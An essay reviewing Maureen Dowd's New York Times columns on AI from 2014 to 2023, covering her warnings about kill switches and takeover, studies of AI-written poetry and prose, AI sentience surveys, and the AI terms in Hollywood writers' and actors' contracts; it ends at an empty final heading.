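# Maureen Dowd's New York Times columns on ChatGPT and the generative AI boom

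## What Dowd had written about AI before ChatGPT

Maureen Dowd is an American opinion columnist at *The New York Times* who in 2023 wrote four columns about chatbots and the companies that make them. She joined the paper's Washington bureau in 1986, covered the White House and four presidential campaigns, and has had an op-ed column since 1995, according to her biography at Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. In 1999 she won a Pulitzer Prize for what The Pulitzer Prizes called "fresh and insightful columns" on President Bill Clinton's affair with the White House intern Monica Lewinsky. The first of those columns lists Clinton's failings and follows each with "Knew that." Much of her work has the same style, with short paragraphs, nicknames and film references, and focuses far more on the character of powerful people than on their policies. Her usual subjects are politics, Hollywood and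 relations between the sexes, though she occasionally wrote about technology.

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It is a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of human work. A user types a request in ordinary language and the program writes an answer, such as a poem, a school essay or computer code. Similar systems had existed for several years, but mostly programmers had used them, whereas anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT. The Times technology writer Brian X. Chen described the first weeks as a "honeymoon phase" in which people asked for stories about their pets. A former *Newsweek* journalist who admits to being "not a big tech guy" reported in Old Goats' *Wonder and Dread* that AI was already "writing decent condolence notes."

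Schools had to respond almost at once. David Banks, the New York City schools chancellor, banned chatbots in January 2023. Halpern (2023), writing in *The New Yorker*, cites a survey in which more than half of young people called using a chatbot for schoolwork cheating, and nearly half said they were likely to do it anyway. Cheating, jobs and the worth of good prose are things a general columnist can write about without knowing how the software works. By March the Times opinion pages were carrying *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), two linguists and a director of AI at a technology company. Dowd's first column on the program had appeared in January. Her four columns of that year were:

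- *A.I.: Actually Insipid Until It's Actively Insidious* (28 January). Dowd tries ChatGPT, finds its verse poor, and expects its successors to be dangerous.
- *Don't Kill "Frankenstein" With Real Frankensteins at Large* (27 May). Universities are cutting the humanities, she argues, just when people need them to judge AI.
- *Watch Out for the Fake Tom Cruise* (mid-July). She sides with Hollywood's striking writers and actors and asks who gets paid when software learns from human work.
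- *Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse* (2 December). OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive and then taken him back, and Dowd concludes that everyone is at the mercy of a few quarreling founders.

By then she had been writing about AI, on and off, for more than eight years.

### Robots and sharks, 2014

*Silicon Valley Sharknado* (8 July 2014) opens with the trailer for the sequel to *Sharknado*, a television film about a storm that drops sharks on a city, and then moves to "rampaging robots." An interview that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave to the business channel CNBC prompted Dowd's column. Musk said he had invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them, not to make a profit, because he feared an outcome like that of *The Terminator*, in which machines hunt people. He pointed out that the humans in that film had not expected their creations to turn on them.

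Dowd contrasted Musk with several people who looked forward to advanced AI. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, wanted AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and expected computers to overtake it by 2045, a moment he calls "the singularity." He acknowledged that AI had far to go. IBM's Watson system had read 200 million Wikipedia pages, he said, but still did not understand that when John sells Mary his red Volvo, the car changes hands. Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, predicted that algorithms and machines would replace 80 percent of doctors. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had bought the British AI company DeepMind that January. Page was not worried about job losses, because "90 percent of people used to be farmers," and he predicted a "time of abundance" in which people would have more hours for their families.

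Dowd answers all this with jokes. She writes that she comes from "a family of Irish maids" and does not look forward to servitude under her iPhone, and that people with more free time would only spend it staring at their iPads. She does not examine whether Page's comparison with farming holds up, although her last interviewee had given her the material for an answer.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist often called the father of virtual reality, told Dowd that nobody knew how to make a machine that thinks for itself, and that the industry was passing off "a giant mash-up of real brains" as an invented one. He gave the example of translation programs, which at the time searched a huge store of human translators' work for matching phrases and put them together, so their skill came from those translators. The translators received nothing for it and mostly did not know they had contributed, while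 the money went to whoever owned the computers. If companies could gather similar data on doctors, they could in theory assemble a simulated doctor the same way. "We are throwing people out of work based on a fantasy," Lanier said, the fantasy being that machines do the job without human help. He joked that the only person left with a secure job would be Larry Page, because "He owns the damn Cloud computer."

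Translators differ from Page's farmers because their work gave the program its ability to translate, whereas farmers who lost work to tractors had not given the tractors their ability to plow. The translators therefore have a claim to payment that the farmers lacked. A single translator's share may not be worth much, and Lanier gave Dowd no figure, but the claim does not depend on the size of the share.

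Lanier's other point is weaker. "We don't yet understand how brains work, so we can't build one," he told Dowd. That may be true, but a machine could do a brain's work without copying its design, just as an airplane flies without flapping its wings. Lanier's case for payment doesn't depend on this premise, because software that really could reason would still have learned from people who weren't paid.

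The argument was already a few years old when Dowd reported it. In 2010 remarks excerpted on a science blog (Bownds, 2010), Lanier described robot teachers as "high-tech puppetry," with the children in effect teaching themselves. He added that IBM would have earned as much credit for one of its systems by presenting it as a new kind of search engine. In a statement for the website Edge, he compared AI to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god when the real beneficiaries are the priests. He also called the fear of a machine takeover, which Musk shares, a "reactionary, perpetual spasm" set off by the same mythology.

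The two critics in Dowd's column disagree. Musk feared what the machines might do, while Lanier thought such talk hid what their owners were already doing. A person can hold both worries, because a system built from human work might still behave dangerously, but Dowd does not argue for holding both. She gives Lanier the last word instead. The column ends with Silicon Valley "siphoning and pilfering human intelligence," which she calls the "scary bravado of real sharks." Her serious complaint in 2014 was about the companies, and she used the robots mostly for comedy.

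Dowd returned to the subject on 25 April 2015 with a column on *Ex Machina*, Alex Garland's film about a search-engine billionaire who builds an artificially intelligent woman named Ava. "Are women necessary? Not with Ava around," the column began. Dowd read the film as satirizing men who want obliging female robots while also showing the audience several. Her reading annoyed the critic at ComingSoon, who found it "a little too black-and-white" and thought it reduced Ava to a sex robot when the larger question was what a thinking machine would mean for humanity. The complaint has some force, because Dowd was, and remained, more curious about the men who would want to build such a machine.

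### OpenAI, Musk and Lanier, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Dowd interviewed the founders of OpenAI, including Musk and Sam Altman. They had set it up the year before as a nonprofit that promised to guard against dangerous AI, and in 2023 she accused it of dropping that promise. In her January 2023 column, she wrote that those interviews, and others in Silicon Valley, led her to realize "that we are doomed." She was recalling this some years later, in a column full of comic exaggeration, and may well have made her change of mind sound tidier than it was.

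In the spring of 2017, *Vanity Fair* published Dowd's long article on Musk and his campaign against the risks of AI. This account relies on news coverage from that March and on what Dowd has since written in the Times about her reporting. Clancy (2017), in the *Fortune* newsletter *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the article was only "ostensibly" about Musk and thought its merit was in showing where well-known AI enthusiasts stood on the ethics. Kurzweil told Dowd that promise and peril were "deeply intertwined." Andrew Ng, who had just quit as an AI specialist at the Chinese company Baidu, said more drily that he found it fascinating how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation."

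Clancy was skeptical of Musk too. Because Tesla's self-driving cars depend on machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, she wondered whether he was truly frightened or putting on a show. She decided it hardly mattered, since he was making people think about the subject either way. She had a point about public awareness, but his sincerity matters more when someone cites him as an authority on the danger, as Dowd did in later columns.

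Dowd has described the reporting twice since. In *Fast Times at West Wing High* (25 January 2025), she recalled driving around Silicon Valley in 2017 for "a magazine piece," almost certainly this one, to find out whether AI would be "friend or foe." Some of the people she met were buoyant and others wary, and Washington "barely seemed to be on their radar." She was struck by the scale of their ambition, writing that they were trying to create a new species while Washington merely passed laws. In a column from the autumn of 2025, which a newspaper in Washington State reprinted as *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, she says she also met Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, when he was working on how to make an AI system want to keep its off switch once it had begun to modify itself. She had therefore learned about the problem of shutting down an advanced AI from someone researching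 it, well before "kill switch" became one of her stock phrases.

Lanier reappeared that November in a profile that VRROOM has reposted as *VR Pioneer Sees Tech's Dark Side*. The profile barely mentions AI and focuses on social media. Lanier accuses Facebook and Google of selling the power to change people's behavior without telling them who is paying for the change. He wanted both companies to be called "Behavior Modification Empires," which Bownds (2017) used as the title for his excerpt from the interview. The profile contains more of Dowd's later vocabulary than any of the other early pieces. She calls the founders and executives of the big technology companies "the Lords of the Cloud" and reports Lanier's worry that they were getting "high on their own supply." In May 2023 she used both phrases in a single sentence about AI, without mentioning Lanier.

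Her next long conversation with Musk ran in July 2020 as *Elon Musk, Blasting Off in Domestic Bliss*. Most of it concerns his girlfriend, the singer Grimes, their baby and his quarrels on Twitter. In the version reprinted in The Irish Times, Musk also mentions that Grimes had grown "quite worried" about AI because of GPT-3, a text-writing system from OpenAI in the same family as ChatGPT. GPT-3 was then much discussed in Silicon Valley, but Dowd gave it only half a sentence of explanation.

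Dowd was more interested in what Musk's friends called "Elon's crusade," his insistence that people work out safety features for AI before it becomes smarter than they are. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had dismissed him as "hysterical." Musk told her that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, but that this meant only that things would "get unstable or weird." The five years ended in the summer of 2025, and the forecast proved too early. A year later, he told The Economist that in another five years AI might surpass the intelligence of all humans put together.

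### Eric Schmidt, 2021

*A.I. Is Not A-OK* (30 October 2021) was Dowd's last AI column before ChatGPT, or at least her last substantial one. In it, she asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether AI was friend or foe. She had asked him the same question about Google a dozen years earlier, and he had replied, "We claim we're friends." Schmidt was about to publish *The Age of AI* with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

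He would not choose. He said AI was "imprecise" and so could be unreliable as a partner, and that it changed all the time and did things nobody expected. He did not believe in a robot overlord a thousand times smarter than people, but thought humans would have to coexist with systems that were very smart in an unhuman way. When Dowd asked whether Apple's and Amazon's voice assistants, Siri and Alexa, might kill everyone one night, he said no and added, "But they might become your child's best friend."

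Schmidt's most detailed fear was of a military scenario in which a ship's computer tells the captain that a hypersonic missile will hit in 24 seconds and that he must press a button now. The captain has no time to check, and the system is sometimes wrong. Schmidt wanted the United States and China to make sure that people would have time to decide in such cases. He had also chaired a government commission which concluded that America was only "a little bit ahead of China" in AI. Dowd doesn't connect the two remarks, but a race gives each side a reason to keep its own systems running, which is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable way to shut AI down.

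She states her own position in two sentences near the top. She agrees with Musk that building AI without a kill switch is "summoning the demon," and thinks humans could end up as "the family pets," an image she credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. "(If we're lucky.)" she adds. Musk had used the demon line seven years earlier, in an October 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Truthdig's review of *Ex Machina*. The speech came three months after *Silicon Valley Sharknado*.

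The rest of the column supports a different claim, that technology is "already manipulating us" and so the question of losing control to AI "may be passé." Dowd's evidence comes from social media: conspiracy theories that spread "at the speed of light," teenage girls made miserable by Instagram, and Schmidt's admission that he and his colleagues had never imagined governments using social networks against citizens. This is a decent reason to distrust the companies, which had failed to foresee the effects of a simpler product and were now working on a more powerful one, but it is no reason to expect that machines will keep people as pets. Dowd relies on Musk and Wozniak for that prediction. She also quotes Lanier again, who is still scornful of the "science-fiction fantasy" of AI and of the men who see themselves as "life creators."

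Dowd was already using much of her 2023 wording a year before ChatGPT existed. The image of family pets returns in January 2023, this time with a mention of dog bowls. Three of the four 2023 columns mention kill switches, and all four mention the lords of the cloud, although the meaning of that label had changed a little. In 2017, 2020 and 2021 it chiefly meant people who had harvested data and let lies spread, but by December 2023 it meant people who dreamed of making a new species. The image of AI as a growing child, a toddler on its way to a "rebellious teenage phase," first appears in January 2023, when Dowd had a chatbot to try. It is absent from the 2014 column, the 2020 interview and the Schmidt column.

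## The January 2023 column: feeble now, dangerous later

Dowd's *A.I.: Actually Insipid Until It's Actively Insidious* opens with the line "The alien invasion has begun." She writes that unnamed experts think the arrival of advanced AI will be like Martians landing on the National Mall. She describes AI as still a toddler, with parents who "ooh and aah" over it. In her account, it will become a rebellious teenager and then an adult, when humans will be the family pets.

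She then quickly lists her fears. ChatGPT might eliminate millions of jobs. Silicon Valley has talked about kill switches but won't "pull the plug when their baby turns into M3gan," the murderous robot doll in a horror film released that month. AI might spread disinformation too fast for democracy to survive, and "bad actors" might use it to promote bigotry or hijack nuclear weapons. Dowd phrases these last three fears as questions and doesn't answer them.

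Little of this came from new reporting. Dowd's own evidence about ChatGPT was what it wrote for her in an afternoon. Her interviews with Musk and OpenAI's other founders were years old, and she quotes only Musk from them, who said that AI is "great when the emperor is Marcus Aurelius" and less so when the emperor is Caligula. "Mind children," her name for AI systems, is the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase, and the image of family pets is again Wozniak's. Dowd knew Lanier well, but she took his warning that "it will become cheaper to show fakes than to show reality" from an essay in the magazine *Tablet*, probably the one Lanier lists among his writings as "OY, A.I."

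Dowd began by asking ChatGPT to be Shakespeare. It greeted her as "fair sir or madam" and, when she asked whether *The Merchant of Venice* is antisemitic, answered carefully that Shylock was "both villain and victim." It also wrote her a love sonnet with the line "With eyes that shine like stars upon the sea," to which Dowd responded, "Shakespeare, it ain't."

Next she asked to be the heroine of a Shakespearean comedy, and within moments had a five-act plot called *The Clever Maid*. A woman slips away from a ball and finds a chest of jewels behind a hidden door. The nobleman who owns them catches her, is charmed, and explains that he left them there to test the character of a future wife. They marry. Dowd thought it sounded like "a Salma Hayek heist movie." Each act has a single scene, and any trouble the heroine meets is resolved within a sentence.

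ChatGPT then wrote love poems in the style of John Donne, Emily Dickinson and Edgar Allan Poe. It declined to imitate Sylvia Plath because that would be "inappropriate," and Dowd did not pursue the reason. She most enjoyed a rap in the style of Kendrick Lamar about a journalist "who's sharp as a nail." She doesn't mention that both the play and the rap flatter the person who asked for them.

"For now, ChatGPT is typing, not writing," she concludes, echoing Truman Capote's put-down of Jack Kerouac. "The creative spark requires humanity." The column ends, "But soon, A.I. could be sentient. Then we'll need our dog bowls."

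### Mockery of the present, alarm about the future

Almost all of Dowd's mockery is about what ChatGPT could do in January 2023, while almost all of her alarm is about what some later system might do. She connects the two with the word "until" in her headline and the image of a growing child, but neither shows that a feeble system will become a dangerous one. The image relies on our experience of toddlers becoming teenagers, and nobody had seen a writer of weak sonnets become a threat to nuclear weapons. Dowd does not discuss what would have to improve, how fast, or why a more skillful system would also be disobedient. Readers laughing about M3gan are unlikely to notice the omission.

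In *Chatting About ChatGPT and Other A.I. Part 1*, a blog post from that February, Simanaitis noticed that the Sunday paper had shortened the headline to "A.I.: Actively Insidious," probably to fit the layout. The shorter version left out the half of the contrast that Dowd's experiment supported.

Dowd could have made a better argument for her view. A chatbot's weaknesses in one year are poor evidence about chatbots in the next decade, especially when the technology is improving quickly. Disinformation depends more on speed and volume than on good prose, and ChatGPT could already write a five-act plot in moments. Some of its blandness also came from rules that OpenAI had imposed, as the Plath refusal suggests, and another company might not impose them. If this is right, a chatbot can be "insipid" and "insidious" at the same time, because dull text can already do harm when there is enough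 of it.

This argument covers only what people might do with AI. The comparisons to a rebellious teenager and family pets assume a system that acts against people on its own. Dowd still relies on Musk and Wozniak for that idea, as she did in 2021.

### Two rival views from early 2023

In March, Chomsky and colleagues argued that the way systems like ChatGPT learn leaves them with "ineradicable" defects. In their example, "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that gravity caused the fall and that the apple would not have fallen without it. They argued that machine learning can describe and predict but not explain. It finds patterns in huge amounts of data, and can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. If they were right, AI of this type would never mature into the danger Dowd feared.

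In "The False Promise of ChatGPT," Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull were as scornful of ChatGPT's output as Dowd was, and for similar reasons. When Watumull asked whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and would not choose between them, much like its imitation of Shakespeare on Shylock. But they conceded that its programmers had restricted it, so the evasions are weak evidence about what the technology can do. Their linguistic example is even weaker evidence, because they wrote only that such programs "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, and reported no trial in which ChatGPT did so. A lack of understanding would not make the software harmless either, and they themselves feared that it would "degrade our science and debase our ethics."

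The New Republic published a different objection that winter. Its writer had also asked ChatGPT for verse, including a Romantic ode to the basketball player J.R. Smith, and had enjoyed it. The article criticized Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, who had compared AI to the printing press in *The Wall Street Journal*, but the criticism applies to Dowd as well. The writer argued that such predictions depend on "a series of massive leaps at some point in the future," and that nobody had shown the leaps would come. Google's search engine had also improved very fast, then hardly changed for years. The writer also said that a menacing chatbot could do "nothing" to people.

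The writer was right that the prophets had skipped a step. But the article's forecast, that there was no evidence these programs would ever be much more than "a fun new tool," did not hold up. In the autumn of 2025, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) cited AI that solved geometry problems at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad and had an impressive rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Dowd was therefore right that AI would become more capable, and Chomsky and colleagues were too confident about its limits, but this progress does not show that AI will rebel.

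### Whether AI can write

"Typing, not writing" combines a judgment of ChatGPT's verse with a claim about where creativity comes from. Researchers have tested the first many times.

*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery that comes close to repeating what Dowd did that afternoon. They took five poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Dickinson and Plath, then had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate each poet and kept its first five attempts, however bad. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling the real poems from the imitations, and tended to like the imitations more.

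Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the poems and came to much the same conclusion as Dowd. He found no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in the 50 imitations, with one arguable exception. One imitation simply copied Chaucer, and 42 of the other 49 were in four-line stanzas. A simple rule based on stanza and rhyme sorts the human and AI poems correctly about 88 percent of the time, so the readers could have done well had they known what to look for. Most of them rarely read poetry. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that they preferred poems they could easily follow, which may be reasonable but doesn't make the poems good.

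Dowd also knew that a machine had written what she was reading, which affects how people judge a text. In *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read a story by either a human or ChatGPT, and the researchers told half of them that the author was human and half that it was ChatGPT. Participants rated the AI story higher for quality, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, a co-author, discussed the research on Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), which reported that authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI. The published version of the study used only six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, so the preference for AI may partly reflect which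 stories the researchers picked. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments on it with 27,491 participants.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at imitating 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The same writers and 516 general readers then chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written which. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the writers preferred the human prose almost eightfold on quality, while the general readers favored the AI prose.

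The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. The experts' preference reversed, and they now had an estimated 58 percent chance of choosing the AI passage for quality. For general readers, the estimate was 70 percent. The median cost was $81 per author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal, apparently among the same group of writers, so the two papers are not fully independent. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers afterward, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI prose from human prose.

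Poetry shows a similar pattern. For *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean-literature majors ranked poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each judge ranked 40 sets of three, giving two points for first place and one for second. Poems by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about three years newer than Dowd's, averaged 26.2 points per judge without special guidance and 45.0 with guidance on form. Human poems averaged 48.8. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 students and graduates judged poems by established poets and by an AI poet that researchers had developed in a workshop. They identified the human poems as human 54 percent of the time and mistook the AI's poems for human work 52 percent of the time.

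So Dowd's complaint still applies to the poem a chatbot writes when someone just asks for one, as she did, but no longer to the best short passages AI can produce. These tests miss repetition, however, because a person who reads one story can't tell that the program writes nearly the same story for everyone. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews earlier research and calls AI literature "both shallow and narrow." One of the studies it covers compared 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones and found that GPT repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas and a small vocabulary. Another found that plot elements recur across AI stories but rarely across human ones.

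Reader studies can't settle whether "the creative spark requires humanity," because someone could find a passage excellent and still say that nobody was expressing anything in it. The fine-tuning result gives Dowd some support, since the model overtook the trained writers only after learning from an author's complete works. Much of the humanity in its writing came from the training data, as Lanier had argued about translation software in Dowd's 2014 column.

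### Whether AI could soon be sentient

Others had raised the question of AI sentience before Dowd. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a Google engineer made news in 2022 by claiming that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, but most of the field dismissed the claim.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "sentience" for experience that is pleasant or unpleasant, such as pleasure, suffering and desire. It distinguishes this from abilities such as finding one's way or working out what someone else believes, which a system could in principle have without feeling anything. If a chatbot went from writing bad sonnets to good ones, the improvement would not help settle whether it felt anything.

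Asking the chatbot doesn't help much either, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, and its makers can train it to claim or deny having them. ChatGPT told Watumull that it had no subjective experience. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and found that they consistently denied being sentient. The researchers then examined the models' internal activity and found no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. They note that this tests what a model in some sense believes about itself, and that the model could be wrong.

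Capability has some relevance to AI consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that general intelligence needs some of the features that leading theories associate with consciousness, so each more capable generation of AI will have more of them. How much this matters depends on which theory is right, and experts disagree about that.

Most academic experts think current AI systems are not conscious, according to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). It cites a survey by Caviola and Saad of 67 specialists, whose median estimates were a 20 percent chance of digital minds by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, with median estimates of a 25 to 30 percent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034.

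People who study consciousness seem more doubtful. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports on 247 responses that Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers collected through two consciousness conferences in 2025. Only 6 percent said that some current AI systems are conscious, and 39 percent said that some future ones will be, though the survey didn't offer "don't know" as an answer. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind chatbots, believes some AI already has subjective experience, while the physicist Roger Penrose believes ordinary computation can never produce it.

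"Soon, A.I. could be sentient" is therefore a defensible guess, though it is hard to disprove. But it does not imply that people will become pets with dog bowls. A machine would need power over people to keep them as pets, and it could have that power without feeling anything. If an AI system did become sentient, one of the first questions would be whether people were making it suffer.

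## The 2023 columns on the humanities and Hollywood

Dowd finished a master's degree in English literature at Columbia University a few months after she mocked ChatGPT's sonnets. *Don't Kill "Frankenstein" With Real Frankensteins at Large*, which The Irish Times reprinted, appeared two weeks after she graduated. She jokes that she should have taken "a Master of Algorithms," because universities were cutting the subject she had just studied. Harvard's English department had dropped its poetry requirement and was handing out tote bags. The trustees of Marymount University in Virginia had voted unanimously to phase out majors such as English, history and philosophy. Dowd blames the decline of the humanities on phones, social media and students' doubts that reading *Ulysses* would help them pay the rent.

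### Who should judge AI

Dowd thinks the timing is terrible, because Americans are starting to face dangerous questions about technology and "could use an army of thoughtful English majors" to answer them. Leon Wieseltier, the editor of the humanistic journal *Liberties*, told her that people need "to think in nontechnological terms" to tell good innovations from bad ones. He asked whether society would trust "the engineers and the capitalists" to decide right and wrong. Dowd clearly would not trust them, mentioning that Larry Page once accused Musk of being a "speciesist" for favoring humans and writing that the lords of the cloud have no interest in a kill switch.

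Drew Lichtenberg, who has taught theater history at Catholic and Yale universities, was more relaxed. He would "hail the return of the arts and humanities to bohemian weirdos," people like Gertrude Stein's circle who never expected a career from them. Dowd wishes she could agree but finds the decline of language and reading too depressing. Lichtenberg is concerned with art, which can survive on a small number of devotees, while Dowd wants a whole country that reads well enough to argue about AI.

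Wieseltier is right that technical knowledge doesn't settle moral questions. An engineer may know how a chatbot works and have no special insight into whether its makers owe money to the writers it learned from. But Dowd offers no evidence that literature students would judge such questions better. She asks whether this is the moment to let *Frankenstein* and *Paradise Lost* become obsolete, but doesn't say what either would teach a programmer or a senator. *Frankenstein* would have suited her well, since Victor Frankenstein makes a creature and then abandons responsibility for it. Her own reporting also complicates the division between humanists and engineers, because Lanier and Yudkowsky, who had both warned her about AI, work in technology. Her argument is a better case for teaching ethics and literature to many students, including future engineers, than for having many English majors.

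Dowd's one concession is that AI "can be amazing", as it had just discovered an antibiotic that kills a deadly superbug. She then adds that it "may also eventually see us as superbugs." The joke is good, but anyone judging AI the way Wieseltier wants would have to weigh new medicines against the dangers, and Dowd instead moves on to insulting Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis.

### The writers' and actors' strikes

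Dowd's *Watch Out for the Fake Tom Cruise* starts with *S1m0ne*, a 2002 film in which Al Pacino plays a director whose star walks out on him. He secretly replaces her with an obedient computer-generated actress, who wins Oscars and overshadows him. When he destroys her with a computer virus, he faces a murder charge, because everyone believes she was real. Dowd takes the film as a warning to the studios to "be careful what you wish for."

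About 11,500 screenwriters had been on strike since May, and the actors had just joined them. Dowd acknowledges that Covid and streaming had broken Hollywood's business model, but she calls AI a key issue and says the strikers deserve a new deal. The writers feared that algorithms would make them irrelevant, and the actors feared losing control of their digital likenesses. Matthew Belloni of the news site Puck had said on MSNBC that a studio could give a chatbot the script of *The Social Network* and ask for a similar one about Musk. Dowd describes chatbots as "so proficient" that many executives are probably eager to do without screenwriters. In January she had said that ChatGPT was only typing. She doesn't explain the change, but the two views could be compatible, since a studio might well buy a script that she would call typing. She also wonders, on the studios' behalf, whether writers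 would use AI themselves to meet deadlines.

Lanier is again her main source. She repeats his 2014 argument about translators and extends it to actors, who he said should be paid if studios make fake versions of them. The comedian Sarah Silverman had recently joined lawsuits accusing OpenAI and Meta of training their AI on her work without permission. Lanier also imagined a studio asking a computer for a film like *Mission: Impossible* in which no synthetic actor looks enough like a real one to get the studio sued. He said this was "not quite feasible" yet, but he saw no reason why it wouldn't become so.

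Lanier expected some people to feel little sympathy for "very well-paid actors." Dowd could have replied that 87 percent of the union's members earned less than $26,000 a year, according to a union negotiator in The Markup's *The Writers' Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023). Lanier himself answered that the strikes would create "legal precedents" to protect drivers and mechanics. This seems too hopeful, because a union contract binds only those who sign it, although other unions can copy its terms.

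Dowd leaves out how AI could cut a screenwriter's pay without replacing the writer. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers feared studios would generate a first draft with AI and then hire a person to revise it, which pays much less than writing an original. August (2023), who was on the negotiating committee of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), wrote in *My history with AI* that the union wanted to stop AI text from counting as "literary material" or "source material," terms that affect pay and credit. Under the old rules, even a terrible AI draft might have turned a writing job into a lower-paid rewriting job.

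The actors' dispute was partly about what the studios had proposed. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, said the studios wanted to scan background actors and use the scans forever. The studios' negotiating body denied that they would do so without consent or payment.

Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* supports the writers on pay but calls them "dead wrong about AI." Its author had worked out plots, characters and outlines for screenplays, which could take months, and found that ChatGPT could draft the same material in three minutes, so writers could spend their time on the scenes. The article compares the guild to the British print unions, whose year-long strike, begun in 1986, changed nothing about the use of computers that let journalists typeset their own articles. The author argues that if AI can do a writer's job better, the writer should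 lose it. Studios might prefer human writers anyway, because AI-generated material had no copyright protection.

The print strike is a fair warning that a union can't hold off a cheaper method forever, but like Page's 2014 comparison with farming, it leaves out the question of training AI on other people's work. Faster outlining also does little for a writer if the studio then pays for fewer weeks. A reader commented below the article that studios already hired half a dozen writers for four weeks of ideas and left one person to write the scripts, and that AI would let them cut the four weeks to two.

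### The contracts of 2023 and 2026

The writers' 2023 contract largely solved the first-draft problem. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee, and it must disclose any AI material it gives them. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to. Techdirt's complaint that the guild would keep a useful tool from its members therefore doesn't apply to the final terms. The writers kept the right to argue that the contract or other law already forbids using their scripts to train AI, but they did not win a ban.

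The actors ratified their contract that December with 78 percent in favor, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. It covers digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that a studio must describe how it plans to use a replica and get the performer's consent, with exceptions for minor changes. If the replica appears in the film it was made for, the studio generally owes the actor pay for the days the same scenes would have taken in person. Studios also can't use a background actor's replica to avoid hiring that actor.

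These terms address the fear Dowd described, but the film Lanier imagined had no replicas in it. The 2023 contract required studios only to notify the union and bargain over a synthetic performer who resembles nobody in particular. In September 2025 the company Particle6 presented such a performer, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival and announced that talent agencies were interested in representing her. Woodbridge and O'Hare recount in *Dream Machine* (2026) that SAG-AFTRA replied within 48 hours that she was "not an actor" and that the program behind her had trained on the work of "countless professional performers."

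The 2026 contract has stricter AI terms, which the Association of Talent Agents lists in its *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value." They must also show this value compared with using a digital replica, which would require a real actor's consent. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than a human actor's pay. From July 2027, new productions will also need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language. The 2023 contract allowed this without consent.

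According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, much depends on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value," which the two sides did not define. Only 19 percent of members voted on the contract.

The writers gained less on AI in 2026. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the summary "fairly light" on the subject. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers. The actors have a similar clause, but neither union is guaranteed a share of the money. Neither clause covers AI companies that use scripts without a license, which is closer to what Silverman alleged. The guild is pursuing that question in court, and in October 2026 it joined briefs supporting Dowd's employer, *The New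 York Times*, in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Creative jobs since 2023

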